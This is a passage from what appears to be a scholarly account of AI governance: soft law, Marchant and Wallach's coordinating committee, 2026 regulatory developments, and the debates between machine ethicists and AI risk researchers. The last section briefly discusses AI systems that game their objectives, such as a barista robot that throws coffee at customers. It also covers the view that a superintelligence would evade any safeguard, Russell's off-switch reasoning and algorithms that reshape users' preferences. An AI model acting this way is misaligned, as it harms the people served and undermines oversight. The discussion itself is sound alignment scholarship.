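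Environmental groups have sometimes disagreed about working with industry. When Environmental Defense proposed its risk framework with DuPont, a coalition of unions and NGOs published a letter urging everyone with an interest in nanotechnology to reject it. The letter, posted by Beyond Pesticides (2007), carries the names of Greenpeace, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the main American trade union federation. A committee that reserved a seat for NGOs would have to decide which group should fill it.

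The Pew Charitable Trusts funded the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. The Wilson Center described the project's purpose as finding gaps in information and oversight, working out practical ways to close them, and supplying independent analysis. This is close to the monitoring half of a GCC's work. The project ran from 2005 to 2011, and an earlier Pew initiative on food and biotechnology ran from 2001 to 2007. Each lasted six years, which is short for a body meant to follow a technology from the laboratory to the market and beyond.

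A governance coordinating committee (GCC) would work differently from the committees of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Each council committee consists of 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in the question, who meet over a year or two, partly behind closed doors, and produce a consensus report. A GCC would be permanent and open, and it would invite interested parties to take part. It could also discuss the political and cultural sides of a dispute, which a panel limited to technical consensus has to avoid. But it would lack a main reason people trust National Research Council reports, which is that their authors have nothing to gain from the result.

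Marchant and Wallach pointed out that none of these bodies had attempted all the tasks they proposed for a GCC. This makes the proposal more original, but nobody has shown that one organisation can do them all. Some of the difficulties also persisted. Almost two decades after ICON's first meeting, Gov4Nano (2023), a four-year European project, was still studying how civil society and insurers could best take part in governing the risks of nanotechnology.

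### Money, trust and timing

Marchant and Wallach listed four ways to pay for a committee. A legislature could fund a pilot, a private foundation could pay, companies could pay membership fees as they did at ICON, or government and industry could share the cost. Their example of shared funding is the Health Effects Institute, funded by the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. They thought industry money alone would probably be a bad idea, but mentioned that mobile phone companies had paid for safety research through an intermediary group of neutral experts who chose the projects.

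An intermediary of that kind can protect a scientist from a sponsor who dislikes her results, but it would do less for a committee that has to recommend rules for an industry and then ask the same industry for next year's budget. Shared funding looks the most promising of the four, because a committee whose report angers one funder would still have the other.

Industry could also capture a committee through its membership. Adam Thierer, in his Technology Liberation Front review, worried that established companies might dominate a GCC, but he was just as worried about a "heckler's veto", in which a technology's loudest opponents take over and block it. To address both dangers, Marchant and Wallach proposed a steering committee with members from government, industry, NGOs, the sciences and the public. Mueller (2026), who argues for private standards for AI, accepts that industry can capture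 them but thinks careful institutional design and government support can manage the problem.

Changing who sits on the committee would not satisfy some critics. TNI's *Multi-stakeholderism*, a general attack on this style of governance, distinguishes between consulting companies and letting them govern, and objects to making profitability a condition for solving a global problem. Formally, a GCC would only consult companies, but it would look first for remedies that they adopt voluntarily, so a company's refusal could shape much of what it recommended.

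Accountability is the least developed part of the design. Marchant and Wallach asked to whom a GCC would answer and whether it should be public, private or a mixture, but offered only "preliminary thoughts". The steering committee was meant to keep the GCC credible and relevant, but they didn't say whether it could overrule the staff or replace the leader. In 2018 they were still asking who would evaluate a GCC and who would hire its staff. They said the stakeholders should negotiate these points when somebody made a specific proposal. That's reasonable, since a body set up by Congress would need different rules from one set up by a foundation. But it means people are being asked to trust the committee before they know who could dismiss the people running it.

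Marchant and Wallach thought that a GCC could have helped earlier in the debate over genetically modified food, by focusing people on serious concerns, such as herbicide resistance and the effects on small farmers, and setting aside claims that had no scientific support. They expected a GCC to have a much harder time after two decades of dispute. Ronald Bailey asked in Reason whether a committee would reach a different conclusion from the scientific organisations that had found genetically modified crops safe to eat. It probably wouldn't on safety, and people who distrusted those organisations would then have little reason to trust the committee.

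For this reason Marchant and Wallach wanted pilots in AI and robotics or in synthetic biology, where opinions had not hardened and few oversight bodies existed. This fits awkwardly with their main argument, which was that a committee is needed because technologies attract too many uncoordinated bodies. They expected it to do best where there were still few to coordinate. The opportunity also passes quickly. By November 2019 Wallach knew of more than 53 lists of principles for AI. He concluded that the field needed a coordinator even more, and he may well have been right. But he and Marchant had already observed that organisations are sensitive to competition and will avoid a body that seems likely to take over their ideas and authority.

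In a 2013 slide, they asked of their own proposal, "Too complicated? Hopelessly naive?" In 2015 they answered that governments and companies do carry out complicated solutions once they recognise the need, though too often only after a tragedy.

### Too much control or too little

Thierer's objection to the GCC comes from his general view, which he calls "permissionless innovation". He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He thinks most problems can be dealt with once they appear, because nobody can reliably predict them and people adapt well. He doubted that "accomplished elders" would have the foresight Wallach expected of them. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Some users enjoy sharing nearly everything about themselves online, while others want strict privacy, so a committee would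 have to decide whose values to build in.

He also asked how anyone would know which committee was definitive if several claimed the same field, why a future developer should follow guidelines written for older products, and what would stop a company from moving to a country that ignored them. He thought much of the work was already under way, since the Department of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission had helped to develop codes of conduct for technologies such as biometrics and online advertising. He preferred to deal with harms after they occurred, through remedies including product liability, contract law and class actions.

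These remedies work best when somebody can trace the harm to its cause. The woman whose care hours fell could sue the county or the vendor, but she would struggle to prove they had wronged her if nobody could reconstruct how the system arrived at eighteen hours. Liability might still push vendors towards systems they can explain, especially if courts held the lack of an explanation against them. Until courts did so, a body that noticed the problem early would be useful to her.

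Thierer was less hostile to the committee than his slogan suggests. He wrote in 2016 that he would not oppose GCCs that coordinated in the way Wallach described. Thierer (2022) called soft law the "new normal" for governing technology, because Congress had failed to keep up and the agencies were overwhelmed. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, described continuous coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies as essential for heading off risks. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether a central committee should do the coordinating, and how far it should try to act before any harm has occurred.

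Other critics would worry that a committee like this changes nothing. Pauwels stressed that effective oversight needs the government's power to enforce rules as well as flexible standards and codes. Marchant and Wallach conceded that soft law is generally unenforceable and that some companies will not take part. The precedents they cited offer little reassurance, because they credited those bodies with influential reports and with finding gaps in regulation but named no rule or company practice that any of them had changed.

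Another difficulty is that a committee can threaten a company with legislation only if the company believes legislators will act, and the argument for having a committee starts from the observation that they are slow. A company that accepts Marchant and Wallach's argument therefore has good reason to ignore the threat. The threat would be most believable just after a disaster, when legislators are looking for something to pass. A committee with a well-prepared proposal could have a large effect then, but the harm it was supposed to prevent would already have happened.

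Marchant and Wallach later looked for pressure from other sources, including insurers, courts and large buyers. Wallach's claims for soft law also became more modest. In 2015, it was the first option a committee would consider. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen later presented it as a tool to use internationally because governments were moving too slowly towards binding rules with an authority to enforce them.

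## Can voluntary and fast-changing rules control AI?

By 2018 Wallach and Marchant were calling their approach agile governance, meaning oversight that people can revise quickly as a technology changes, usually by relying on soft law first. The coordinating committee they proposed would have no power to punish anyone, so the approach depended on whether voluntary rules could change what companies do. They suggested several ways to pressure companies that ignored such rules. Some have worked in other fields, but there is little evidence so far that they work for AI.

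### What agile governance meant

Wallach and Marchant thought the pacing problem was getting worse because AI development was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down. In *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (Wallach and Marchant, 2019), they argued that regulators would either fail to write rules in time or rush out bad ones, which would be obsolete almost as soon as they took effect.

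In a longer version of their 2018 paper, which appears in Wallach's Hastings Center report, they divided the available tools into two groups. Laws, regulations and most soft law work from the top down, while other safeguards, which they called "process soft governance", work from the bottom up inside the companies and laboratories that build AI. These safeguards include technical fixes, corporate AI officers, and review boards that examine risky systems before release. Marchant also put machine ethics in this second group, and counted Asimov's three laws as an early piece of soft law. A care robot that weighs its duties would therefore be one such safeguard, and a board that could stop the company from selling it would be another.

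They expected existing law and bioethics standards to cover most medical uses of AI without new rules, which would leave the committee free to work on broad problems such as unemployment and military AI.

The World Economic Forum took up the term agile governance in the same years. According to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, Wallach co-chaired the Forum's council on Technology, Values, and Policy for its 2016–2018 term. In January 2018 the Forum launched an initiative on agile governance. *How governance is changing in the 4IR* (Elmi and Davis, 2018) described it as a way to shorten the lag between a new technology and the policy for it. The overlap makes some influence likely but doesn't show who took the term from whom.

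The World Economic Forum also used the term more loosely. Its *Agile Governance* (2018) defines it as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" that is no longer the work of governments alone. This is so broad that few people would oppose it. The examples that Elmi and Davis gave are more informative. They mention government policy labs, such as Denmark's MindLab, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a product under special rules, as Sweden did for self-driving cars in Gothenburg. They also mention self-regulation through the Partnership on AI, a consortium that large technology companies founded, which is the only one of these examples that replaces government rules with voluntary ones.

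A year later, the World Economic Forum's white paper *Global Technology Governance* (2019), produced with Arizona State University and the Thunderbird School of Global Management, distinguished working around existing institutions from reforming them. It acknowledged that few groups, if any, had managed the reform. It also listed ways to make binding law easier to revise, such as compulsory review dates and clauses under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. In 2017 Rwanda began writing binding drone rules that wouldn't need rewriting for every new design, because they let a company test any new aircraft if it could prove that the aircraft met a minimum level of safety.

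Voluntary rules and fast-changing rules are therefore different things, although people who argue for soft law tend to treat them as the same. A voluntary code can go out of date like any statute, and it may never be finished. South Korea's government began a robot ethics charter in 2007, and according to Marchant it had not posted a final version by 2019.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried and failed to make its binding rules more agile. The agency traditionally approves a medical device once, assuming it will not change, but machine-learning devices can keep changing afterward. The FDA explored a more flexible scheme for complex software and concluded in 2022 that its governing statute did not allow it. Marchant (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, called this a clear example of an outdated statute blocking a new form of governance. He was right about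 the statute, but only Congress could change it, so faster oversight in this case required new hard law.

### Indirect enforcement

Because soft law lacks direct enforcement, Wallach and Marchant proposed recruiting people who already have influence over a company or researcher to make compliance a condition of something that company or researcher needs. They also wanted governments to find ways to punish anyone whose breach of a soft standard led to harm, though such penalties would mean that compliance was hardly voluntary.

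Their main example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law. The FTC can act against "deceptive and unfair" business practices, and in recent decades it has treated a company's broken public promise as a deception. If a company advertised that its care robots follow an industry code on privacy and then sold the patients' records, the FTC could act against it even though the code was voluntary. But a competitor that promised nothing would be safe from this kind of action, so companies may learn to promise less. A company can also make a promise too vague to break. Marchant complained that soft law is often worded too generally for anyone to measure compliance easily.

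In April 2021 the FTC announced that it would use its existing powers, including two credit laws from the 1970s, to keep AI systems fair, transparent and truthful. Marchant reported that it had since acted against several products and had introduced a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement, which makes a company destroy the offending algorithm. These cases show that old statutes can be applied to new technology. They are much weaker evidence for soft law, because the FTC was enforcing statutes and Marchant did not describe any of the companies as having broken a voluntary AI code.

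Courts could use soft law in negligence cases, where they must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. A well-known private standard, such as one from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), can help show what reasonable care is. Wallach and Marchant described such a standard as a partial shield for companies that meet it and a sword against those that don't. It might help the woman whose care hours were cut by an opaque system, because she could show that the vendor had skipped a test that careful vendors run. But she could sue only after losing the hours. This protection for companies that meet a standard also gives an industry a reason to write itself an easy one.

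Marchant has since proposed writing the liability shield into state law. His "Private Standards as Liability Shields", listed in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology's *Gary E. Marchant — Articles*, presents this as a way for American states to regulate AI while the federal government declines to do so and threatens states that try. A statute would make the protection more predictable, but it would require legislatures to act, and soft law was supposed to reduce the need for that.

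Insurers can act before anyone is hurt, when a company applies for liability cover. After their losses on asbestos, they became wary of products with unknown and possibly unlimited risks. Wallach and Marchant reported that insurers increasingly required nanotechnology companies to have a risk management programme, which often included a commitment to a voluntary code. But an insurer that doesn't understand an AI system may exclude it from the policy, and a very rich company may be able to do without insurance. Insurers are also concerned with harms that lead to claims, and a gradual loss of privacy across a population might never lead to one.

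Procurement works through large buyers, who can write a standard into their contracts. A company without ISO 9001, an international certificate for quality management, faces no fine but loses any customer who insists on it. The county that bought the care software could have refused every system that could not explain its decisions. But the buyer has to want the safeguard enough to pay for it, and the people who would benefit are often not the buyer. Some buyers may also not know what to ask for. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues that soft law can help them buy responsibly.

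The remaining ways to enforce a voluntary code apply to research. Funding agencies could refuse grants to scientists who ignored the code, universities could check compliance in annual staff reviews, and journals could reject the papers. Journals have done this successfully in at least one field. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant wrote that the top journals publish stem cell research only from authors who show that they followed agreed standards, and that this had been a powerful incentive. Stem cell biologists need those journals for their careers, but an AI company can pay for its own research and publish the results on its own website, so funders and journals can mainly put pressure on academics.

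In the same Carnegie Council article, Marchant raised a more general difficulty, which is that companies have good reason to follow a guideline that makes their products work with other companies' products or improves their reputation, but it is much harder to get them to follow one that costs them money, such as a rule against using AI to manipulate customers. This is a serious limitation, because governance is needed mostly for things companies would not do voluntarily.

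### The survey of 634 programmes

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy analyst at Arizona State University, reviewed existing soft law for AI and describe the results in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They did a scoping review, which maps what exists on a subject without testing how well any of it works. They included programmes that met their definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI, and had appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634, the earliest from 2001, and labelled each with up to 107 variables and themes. About 90 percent dated from 2017 to 2019.

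Most of the programmes gave advice. According to *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the survey, 344 were recommendations or strategies and 158 were sets of principles, together 79 percent of the total. Only 60 were standards, and 16 were certification or voluntary programmes. Insurers, judges and buyers could most easily use these last kinds, so few programmes suited the indirect routes. Governments had created more than a third of the programmes, which surprised Marchant, because people usually associate soft law with companies and private organisations.

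Only about 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Gutierrez and Marchant's Brookings article puts both in a single broad category, so a programme could qualify by training staff or setting up an internal committee, as well as by having an outside body check compliance. The share with a mechanism that could detect a company breaking its commitments was therefore probably well below 30 percent, although some organisations may have had procedures they didn't publish. Gutierrez and Marchant analysed only the texts of the programmes, so their survey also can't show how many companies complied.

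The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours limited government, funded a project on soft law for AI at the same Arizona State centre. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) says the project examined soft law as an alternative to regulation that can hinder innovation. This calls for some caution about the centre's enthusiasm for soft law, but it gives little reason to doubt the 30 percent figure, because that figure weakens the case for relying on voluntary rules.

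*Soft law 2.0* proposes building incentives and mechanisms into every programme from the beginning, because programmes without them may never take effect or may serve only as "ethics-washing". One incentive it lists is the wish to avoid stricter law. Video game publishers, for example, created their own rating system to keep the government from interfering in their business.

### A step towards law, or a way to avoid it

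Soft law may prevent hard law if companies accept voluntary rules to avoid binding ones. Marchant emphasised the more hopeful possibility that soft law gives people experience of which rules work and gradually "hardens" into regulation. His example in 2019 was a California resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, 23 principles for AI from a 2017 conference. The example is weak because a resolution expressing support doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

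In April 2018 the European Commission disappointed many members of the European Parliament by promising guidelines for AI instead of new regulation. Three years later it proposed the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and requires "high-risk" uses to pass an assessment. This order fits the idea that soft law prepares the way for hard law, though it doesn't show that the guidelines led to the Act.

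Both supporters and critics of soft law can cite nanotechnology. In the Carnegie Council article, Marchant recalled that some people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern it, and that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. He meant this as a warning against waiting for legislators. Someone who suspected soft law of delaying regulation could point out that voluntary programmes multiplied over the same fifteen years and no such law followed, although nobody can say what Congress would have done without those programmes.

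Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compared two American cases to find the conditions under which soft law becomes binding. In the successful case, a 2013 executive order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write a framework for managing cybersecurity risks. NIST released it the next year as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework, so the agencies were already used to it when a new executive order made them adopt it in 2017. An agency that did badly could lose part of its technology budget. Government contractors had to adopt the framework too, and Ohio and several other states later gave companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security met a recognised standard such as NIST's.

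The unsuccessful case was the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary list of seven rights over personal data that the Obama administration published in 2012. Obama said he would work with Congress to turn it into law. In 2015 his administration drafted a bill that would have let the FTC enforce it. Industry called the draft excessive, while advocacy groups complained that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored the bill.

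Liu attributed the difference to the government's means of pressure. The government controls its own agencies' budgets and chooses its contractors, but it isn't Facebook's customer and doesn't fund Google. This explanation is plausible, but two cases can't establish it. It suggests that procurement is the most promising of Wallach and Marchant's routes, at least for companies that want government contracts. It also shows how limited the framework's success was, since the framework is still voluntary for most private companies that run critical infrastructure. Nor does its wide adoption by itself mean that there were fewer breaches.

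### Voluntary and binding rules in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, under which companies can voluntarily submit unreleased frontier models (the most advanced AI models) for federal testing up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. The order forbids mandatory licensing. Liu called the order a textbook example of soft law and "a good place to start" but "a poor place to stop". The ban on licensing makes it doubtful that the administration intended the order as a first step towards binding rules. But people who work on AI policy immediately called on Congress to make the reviews compulsory, and the federal government buys enough AI that it could make them a condition of its contracts.

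Liu also cited a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. She took this as a reason to doubt that soft law would reassure the public. This lack of confidence may be as much of a problem for hard law, since the government would have to write and enforce it.

On 29 September companies signed a second set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls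 are due by 31 January 2027.

Neither deadline had passed by early December, so it is too early to know whether the accord works. It is more specific than most of the programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant surveyed, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. How much the auditors achieve will depend on what the companies let them see and publish. If a company falsely told the public that it had met its commitments, the FTC would have a case close to the one Wallach and Marchant imagined in 2018.

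The FTC was already investigating two of the six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency was relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

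Wallach and Marchant wanted to use this same legal power against broken promises, but neither report shows that the FTC was acting over a breach of a voluntary code. For now, the investigation is better evidence that existing hard law can reach AI companies. Few sets of principles can put as much pressure on a company as an investigation that makes it expect to redesign its models.

Binding rules proved easy to postpone in Europe. In early 2023, Marchant expected the EU to finish the AI Act that year and the act to take effect in 2024. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply on 2 December 2026,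 just over four months after the amendment came into force. European legislators could evidently move quickly when they agreed on the harm, though supporters of soft law could take the postponed duties as confirmation that legislation is too slow for AI. If the new dates hold, companies will first face the high-risk duties more than nine years after the Commission chose guidelines over regulation.

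## What happened when machine ethicists met AI risk researchers?

Wendell Wallach and James Moor met many of the leading researchers on catastrophic AI risk in January 2015, at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. The institute, founded the year before, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters. It then paid for three workshops at The Hastings Center, where machine ethicists and AI researchers argued about how to make AI behave well. They got to know each other's work and agreed that superintelligence deserved some attention, but there is little evidence that either side changed its methods because of the other.

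### Puerto Rico

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January in San Juan. Its organising committee included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) suggests that the organisers thought the most important topics were economics, human-level AI and the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. These topics filled the first two days, apart from an opening talk on law. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke about the explosion, Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the panel, and one of the questions was whether friendly AI was possible.

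The last morning was devoted to law and ethics. According to the session's description, which began with liability, makers of self-driving cars would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks if their cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States. The programme does not name Wallach or Moor as a speaker or panellist, although both are in the group photograph.

Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he and Moor were the only people at the conference who had been active in machine ethics. In 2024 he told the Carnegie Council that 89 people had attended and that three or four of them were actively involved in ethics. He was counting ethicists narrowly, since the photograph also shows Bostrom, Toby Ord and Huw Price, all philosophers with an interest in existential risk. Almost none of the philosophers who had spent the previous decade trying to program moral decisions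 were there, even though the two groups had some personal contact. Bostrom had helped start the Yale working group that Wallach later chaired.

Wallach also noticed that few people had come from engineering ethics, resilience engineering and the study of complex systems, the fields he had drawn on for *A Dangerous Master*. In his draft report on the workshops, he concluded that the organisers either knew little about this work or did not consider it a high priority.

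Many AI researchers had only recently begun to worry about superintelligence. In 2009 Bart Selman of Cornell and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired a panel on AI's long-term future for the field's main professional association, and its members were generally sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. At the Puerto Rico meeting, Selman said that most AI researchers now had some concern about superintelligence because of recent breakthroughs in machine perception and learning. Some researchers disliked how the subject had been raised, and thought engineers could have improved basic safety without alarming the public about AGI (AI that matches humans across most tasks).

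During the meeting, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on AI safety. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) also reports the gift. Wallach applied for a grant to bring the separate fields together, with Russell, Selman and Gary Marchant as his co-chairs. The recommended amount was $180,000 (Kumar, *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, 2016), less than 2 percent of what Musk had promised.

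### Three workshops

The first workshop took place at The Hastings Center in Garrison, New York, from 24 to 26 April 2016. (The draft report says the series began in autumn 2015, but Russell's essay in the same report also gives April 2016.) The second began on 30 October 2016, and the third followed in spring 2018. Between 20 and 25 people attended each.

The draft report lists about fifty participants. Several came from organisations worried about catastrophic risk. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Daniel Dewey made grants for research on the risks of advanced AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, and Andrew Critch worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had founded. Participants from machine ethics and robot ethics included Colin Allen, Ronald Arkin, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara University, and Selmer Bringsjord,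 who writes moral rules in formal logic. Moor and the Andersons are not listed. Other participants included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. The list does not show who attended which workshop, so we cannot tell from it whether Soares and Bringsjord, for example, ever debated in person.

Wallach meant the first workshop mainly as an introduction. He told Kumar he hoped people would see "they weren't all reinventing the wheel". The organisers left out law, autonomous weapons and technological unemployment, which other groups were already working on. Marchant and Wallach presented their governance coordinating committee, and nearly everyone agreed to help with a version for AI.

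The second workshop concentrated on value alignment and machine ethics. Most of those invited were scientists, including some who had never worked on the problem. Wallach said the tension was between people who thought the problem could be solved and people who deeply doubted it. In his view, the philosophers and social scientists exaggerated the difficulties and the computer scientists underestimated them. He imagined a utility function, the formula by which a machine ranks outcomes, that needed 100,000 inputs. He thought AI researchers might identify 50,000 or 60,000 of them unaided and would need ethicists to find the rest. Wallach's description of the partnership is generous, but he accepts the computer scientists' view that the answer will be a utility function, which Vallor disputed.

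Wallach described these tensions to a larger audience, including many AI risk researchers, in January 2017 at the Future of Life Institute's second big conference, in Asilomar, California. The slides for his talk, *Silo-Busting* (Wallach 2017), list disagreements over terminology, near-term problems versus existential risk, and "naysaying v. ways forward". He spent much of the talk on governance, and many of the remaining slides present the coordinating committee.

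The conference produced the Asilomar principles. Under the principle on value alignment, designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to give assurance that the systems' goals and behaviour will match human values throughout their operation. The principle does not specify a method, so a machine could satisfy it with or without reasoning about right and wrong. It also does not specify whose values should count.

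### Whether to worry about AGI

Some participants in the workshops came mainly to prevent harm from AGI or superintelligence. Others thought AGI was speculative, unlikely, or not worth much consideration for another 10 or 20 years. A few added that discussing it would frighten the public and might make a useful field lose support. Vallor's essay in the draft report describes a related worry among machine ethicists that talk of existential risk would draw money and policymakers' attention away from the harms of existing systems.

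This concern with public opinion also influenced the AI researchers' vocabulary. According to the draft report, the phrase "provably beneficial AI" caught on partly because words such as "safety" and "control" suggest danger. The new phrase was more reassuring, but it implied a stronger guarantee than Russell had claimed. He claimed that, under certain assumptions, a machine built as he proposed would have positive expected value for the person it served, which still allows for bad outcomes.

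The participants also disagreed about whether work on present-day systems would help with AGI. Some of those worried about superintelligence thought it would not. They expected a superintelligent machine to get around any safeguard that stood between it and its goals, so its designers would have to get the goals right. On this view, building a care robot that responds well when a patient refuses medication would not help researchers build a safe superintelligence.

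Their critics replied that nobody yet knew what kind of machine a superintelligence would be, and that this would depend partly on how today's problems were solved. The draft report uses deep learning as an example. If engineers could find out how a deep learning system reached its decisions, the same methods would be useful later. Otherwise, there would be a strong case for keeping such systems out of critical uses, and more advanced AI might then develop from another technique.

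The critics are right that near-term research can matter to AGI, particularly research on seeing inside a system. Their argument gives less support to the Andersons' kind of machine ethics, because a principle learned from a few cases of refused treatment may not carry over to a more capable system. And companies may deploy a technique that nobody fully understands if it is profitable enough.

### Preferences or moral reasons

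The sharpest disagreement was over value alignment. The machine ethicists thought the approach, as AI researchers first described it, lacked rigour and would probably fail. AI researchers tended to think ethicists made things too complicated. The draft report contains an essay from each side, Vallor's "Value Alignment and Machine Ethics" and Russell's "Towards Provably Beneficial AI".

Machine ethicists and AI risk researchers agreed that giving a machine a goal can be dangerous, because any goal that people can write down leaves out most of what they care about, and a machine good at finding new strategies will find some that exploit the omissions. Vallor used the example of a robot barista that has to get coffee to customers as quickly as possible and discovers that the fastest way is to throw it in their faces. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what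 he had asked for.

Russell thought it was a mistake to give machines fixed objectives at all. He wanted machines whose actions could be expected to achieve *our* objectives, which the machines would have to discover. He started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers which goals would explain it. Russell's group at Berkeley had turned this into a cooperative game between a person and a machine. The person acts roughly according to their preferences. The machine's sole objective is to satisfy those preferences, and it takes into account its uncertainty about what they are.

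The machine defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want. Suppose a patient has refused his tablets and the care robot is considering an e-mail to his doctor. It estimates a 60 percent chance that he would be glad of the e-mail, which it scores as +10, and a 40 percent chance that he would hate it, which it scores as −10. Sending the e-mail without asking has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks him first and sends the e-mail only if he agrees, the expected value is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, so it asks. The same uncertainty gives it an incentive to let him switch it off, since he will mostly do so when it is about to do something he doesn't want.

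The result depends on the numbers and the patient. If the question would annoy him enough to subtract 5 points, asking is worth only 1, and the robot sends the e-mail without asking. If the robot is already certain of what he wants, it gains nothing by asking. If he is confused and often gives the wrong answer, his answers are less useful. Russell recognised the first difficulty, and listed the trade-off between the drawbacks of asking and the harm of a mistake among the unsolved problems in his approach.

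Russell's robot might treat the patient just as considerately as the Andersons' robot, but for different reasons. The Andersons' robot weighs a duty to respect his decision, while Russell's has no such duty and asks permission because asking scores higher. It would ask which television channel he preferred for the same reason. Vallor pointed out that such value-aligned machines "could remain entirely amoral in their own reasoning" as long as their goals stayed in line with human values. Machine ethicists already knew the general idea from Moor's cash machine, which also behaves acceptably without considering ethics.

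One of Vallor's three main objections was that justice, dignity and freedom are not preferences, and that a machine which treats them as quantities to maximise will get them wrong. People rightly put freedom above safety when they refuse to lock someone in a padded room, and safety above freedom when they make him wear a seat belt. No fixed formula covers both cases, yet people can explain and defend each decision. A person's current or past preferences are also an unreliable guide to what anyone ought to do. A depressed patient, for example, may sincerely prefer to go without his insulin.

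She also objected to learning from behaviour. Much of what people do is unsafe, selfish or cruel, so somebody would have to choose good examples for the machine, and that choice requires moral judgement. Finally, she argued that a machine that learned only the outward pattern of good conduct would not know the reasons for it, so it couldn't explain its moral intentions, answer for the results, negotiate when values conflict, or learn from a moral mistake.

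Russell replied with an example about charity. Alice and Bob each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless woman with two young children. Alice does it by reflex. Bob is moved by Connie's situation and considers giving the money to a shelter before deciding to give it to her. One may reasonably think Bob's act has a value that Alice's lacks. But if Alice and Bob are machines with no inner experience, Russell saw little reason to prefer Bob. He argued that people build machines to bring about consequences, and if the consequences are the same, the computation that led to them does not matter morally.

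That is persuasive if the consequences are the same, but Vallor's argument was largely about whether they would be. If the shelter is open and Connie's children need a bed more than she needs a dollar, Bob may notice and Alice won't. Vallor's argument depends on moral reasoning making machines behave better in unfamiliar situations, and Russell's depends on preference learning doing just as well there. Neither had an experiment that compared the two approaches.

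Russell's approach is less open to the charge of copying bad behaviour than Vallor's essay suggests. He wanted a machine to work out what people are trying to do, allowing for the limits of human thought, rather than imitate them. When a chess player blunders, he wrote, a machine should not conclude that the player wanted to lose. This deals with honest mistakes, but not with people who want bad things and are good at getting them.

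On that last point, Russell's list of unsolved problems gives Vallor some support. He asked whether machines should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice, and which preferences count when, as Kahneman argued, people remember an experience as better or worse than it felt at the time. A machine serving many people would also have to divide its help among them, and anyone who seemed to have exceptionally intense desires could claim a larger share. A machine could also satisfy people by changing what they want. Russell believed that social media algorithms had already done this by pushing users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably.

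Russell, Critch and their colleague Nishant Desai had found a further puzzle. When people who share a machine have different beliefs about the future, an efficient arrangement gives more weight over time to the preferences of those whose predictions come true. For example, if two sisters shared a robot that looked after their father and disagreed about whether he would recover, the sister who turned out to be right would gradually get more say over his care. Russell admitted that the consequences for moral philosophy were "unsettling".

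Observing people more closely isn't enough to answer any of these questions. Somebody has to decide that malice doesn't count, or that accurate forecasters shouldn't gain power over everyone else. Russell could reply that people can make such decisions in advance and build them into the machine. In Wallach and Allen's terms that would only be operational morality, and it would fail in situations nobody had foreseen.

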